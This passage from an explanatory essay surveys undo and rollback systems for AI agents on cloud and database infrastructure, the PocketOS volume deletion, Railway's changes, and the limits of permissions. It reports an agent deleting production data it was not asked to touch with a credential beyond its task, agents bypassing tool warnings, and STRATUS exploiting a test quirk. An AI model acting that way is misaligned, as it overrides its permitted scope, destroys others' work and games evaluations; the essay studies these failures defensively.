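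GoEX pairs each action with an action that reverses it. Developers can supply the pairs, or the model can write the reversing action, in which case GoEX records whether the reversal worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong "at most once", though a single error can be enough to lose a database. For databases, GoEX can instead hold a change open until the user accepts it, but other users may have to wait. When an action can't be undone, such as sending an email, GoEX limits the damage by giving the agent only the credentials the task seems to need. It chooses these by searching the user's request for the name of a service. The paper reports no experiments.

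Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tested undo on simulated cloud failures. Their system repairs a failure as follows:

1. It records the current state.
2. It runs up to 20 commands, while no other agent in the system may change anything.
3. It calculates the severity of the failure, μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L. A is the number of alerts, V the number of broken service agreements and L the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w set how much each counts.
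4. It keeps the changes if μ has not risen. Otherwise it reverses them, latest first, and may try another plan.

STRATUS refuses actions it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The table shows its results with the model GPT-4o on 13 repair problems.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds |
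| Retries without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| Retries with undo | 9 | 812 seconds |

Retrying helped little unless each attempt started from a clean state. The sample is small, however, and the results on a second benchmark are less convincing. STRATUS solved nine of its 18 problems, but in eight problems it exploited a quirk of the test, in which restarting the failing program made the fault disappear.

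Step 4 can also leave harm in place on shared systems, because it reverses a change only if the total severity rises. If all alerts count equally, a repair that clears three alerts for one team and causes two for another would stay. Harm that triggers no alert, such as the loss of the monthly invoicing job's volume, does not count. The lock in step 2 applies only to STRATUS's own agents, so an engineer who changes the same resource during a repair could lose that work when STRATUS restores the earlier state.

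*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a system that checks in a sandbox whether it can reverse an action before taking it. Its rollbacks succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 55% when a model made repairs directly. It harmed 5.2% of previously unaffected services, compared with 25.6% for direct repairs.

Undo is harder when a remote service offers no way to restore an earlier state. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *Planarian*, a program that sits between the agent and such services. Before the agent changes rows in a database, for example, Planarian saves the old values so it can write them back. It also tells the agent which state it has restored, since the earlier conversation still describes changes that have been undone. Planarian added only 1% to 3% to the time administration tasks took. But it covers only operations for which someone has built support,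 and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the reversing actions must exist and succeed.

Restoring an agent's earlier state without accounting for remote changes can cause new harm. In an example from *ACRFence*, an agent transfers 500 dollars and then crashes, and the framework restores it to a point before the transfer. The agent then generates a new reference number and pays again, so the bank accepts the second payment as a separate one. In *UndoBench* (2026), agents that simply retried produced duplicate effects in 512 of 960 trials.

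Undo has a poor record in everyday use. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, found 128 public reports of people using a recovery feature of an agent system in real work. The feature fully recovered the work in 19 cases, partly recovered it in 54 and failed in 45, with 10 unclear. Rollback succeeded fully in one of 15 reports. In one failure, the undo command in the programming tool Aider also removed the user's own unsaved changes. In another, undo in Kilo Code missed edits that helper agents had made.

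Most of these reports come from bug trackers, where people rarely describe a successful undo, so the reports don't show how often undo fails. There is stronger evidence that none of the 38 systems in practical use could reverse changes an agent had already made in an outside service. For now, a company with agents on a cloud account has to rely mainly on the provider's delays and backups.

### Are these failures of tools or of agents?

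Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that such accidents "aren't really agent failures" and that the tools are at fault. For decades, he writes, database tools have been built on the assumption that users know exactly what they are doing and are to blame for any loss. A tool might include a command that erases everything without checking whether the database is in production. New users made these mistakes long before agents did. On this view, better warnings won't help much, because agents often bypass them, and the tool should not offer the dangerous action at all.

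Madden leads the engineering team for Prisma's database software, and his article promotes its new version. That version has no command to reset a database. An agent can still approve the loss of data, but only for the tables and columns listed in the current plan. Every database stores a marker showing the version of its structure, and a planned change runs only if that version matches the one it was planned for.

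People with no such product to sell have made parts of the same argument. Grigorev blames the deletion of his platform on a process that let the agent reach production, rather than on the agent.

An accident at Railway shortly before the PocketOS deletion supports this view. On 13 April 2026, a customer posting as antjanlaban reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong one of two volumes through the same API call. The deleted volume held production data. The customer did not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours for recovery. Railway's staff therefore already knew that volumes deleted through the dashboard could be recovered and those deleted through the API could not.

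After the PocketOS incident, Railway removed the difference by applying the 48-hour delay to volumes deleted through the API, a change announced in its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May. Abdelwahab writes that the company now delays deleting the backups as well. If an agent repeated every mistake made at PocketOS, the customer should now be able to restore the volume without waiting for Railway to find a hidden copy. Railway did this without any change to the model, which is strong evidence that the platform caused much of the damage.

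The change protects only volumes, so an agent with the database's password could still empty the tables inside one. Railway changed less about its tokens. Abdelwahab promised only to make their scope clearer to users. When a customer, dimau, asked for a read-only token in the Railway forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, the accepted answer was that none existed. It suggested instructing the agent to ask before destructive actions, which again relies on the agent to comply.

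Blaming the tools also leaves out the agent's own decision. At PocketOS, the agent deleted something nobody had asked it to delete, using a credential nobody had given it for the task. Railway's delay makes such a decision much less harmful but no less likely.

### What permissions can't express

Permissions record what an account may do, but not what the user wants done. Giving Ana's agent its own identity would not have protected her colleagues' jobs, because its role legitimately covered every job on the cluster.

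A narrow token has the same limit. In the example where the production service `invoices` had come to depend on a staging volume, a token restricted to staging would have allowed the deletion, because the volume was in staging. The token would not have shown that `invoices` read from it. Prisma's version marker has a similar gap. If staging and production are at the same version, a change meant for one will pass the check on the other. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds the production keys from connecting directly.

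Separation therefore protects resources that it puts out of the agent's reach, whether the agent lacked a fact, failed to look it up or disregarded it. It doesn't protect anything the agent can still reach, so for those resources the agent needs the fact or a check that will stop it.

### Harm that undo can't reverse

Even a perfect restoration does not undo the time other people spent without a service. PocketOS recovered its data, but the rental firms had already had to deal with customers without being able to look up their bookings. STRATUS's guarantee has the same limitation. In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 15 to 30 during a failed repair before undo returns it to 15. Chen and colleagues call the rise hidden because other agents don't see it, but the service's users would.

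Messages and disclosures also cannot be undone. An agent can send a correction after a mistaken email, and a company can replace a leaked password, but neither makes the recipient forget what they read. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) therefore does not count a restored file as proof that a disclosure has been undone.

Lost computation is less visible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the time an agent has already used as unrecoverable. Any work that an interrupted job has not saved is also lost. Suppose the eleven jobs that Ana's agent stopped by mistake each saved their progress every four hours. They would lose an average of two hours of work each, or 22 hours in total. If each job used eight processors, that would be 176 processor-hours, even if someone restarted every job immediately. Saving more often would reduce the loss without requiring the agent to know anything about the jobs.

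### The costs of separation

Separate accounts require more credentials, more settings and often duplicate servers. Grigorev says he would use separate accounts for development and production if he had a team for each service, but that this is too much work for one person. He also decided against a tool that applies production changes only after approval, because he would be approving his own requests. He settled for separate Terraform projects within one AWS account, along with deletion protection and the nightly exports.

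Some tasks involve both environments, such as copying production data into staging for a realistic test or moving a finished change from staging to production. According to Railway's *Public API*, each project token works in only one environment, so the agent would need two tokens or a broader one that covers both. Either way, it again has to know which environment it is acting on.

A company can avoid this by letting the agent prepare a change in staging while a separate service, which alone holds the production key, applies it. In July 2026 Prisma announced such a service, which would also take a backup first. Whoever approves the change still has to know what depends on the database.
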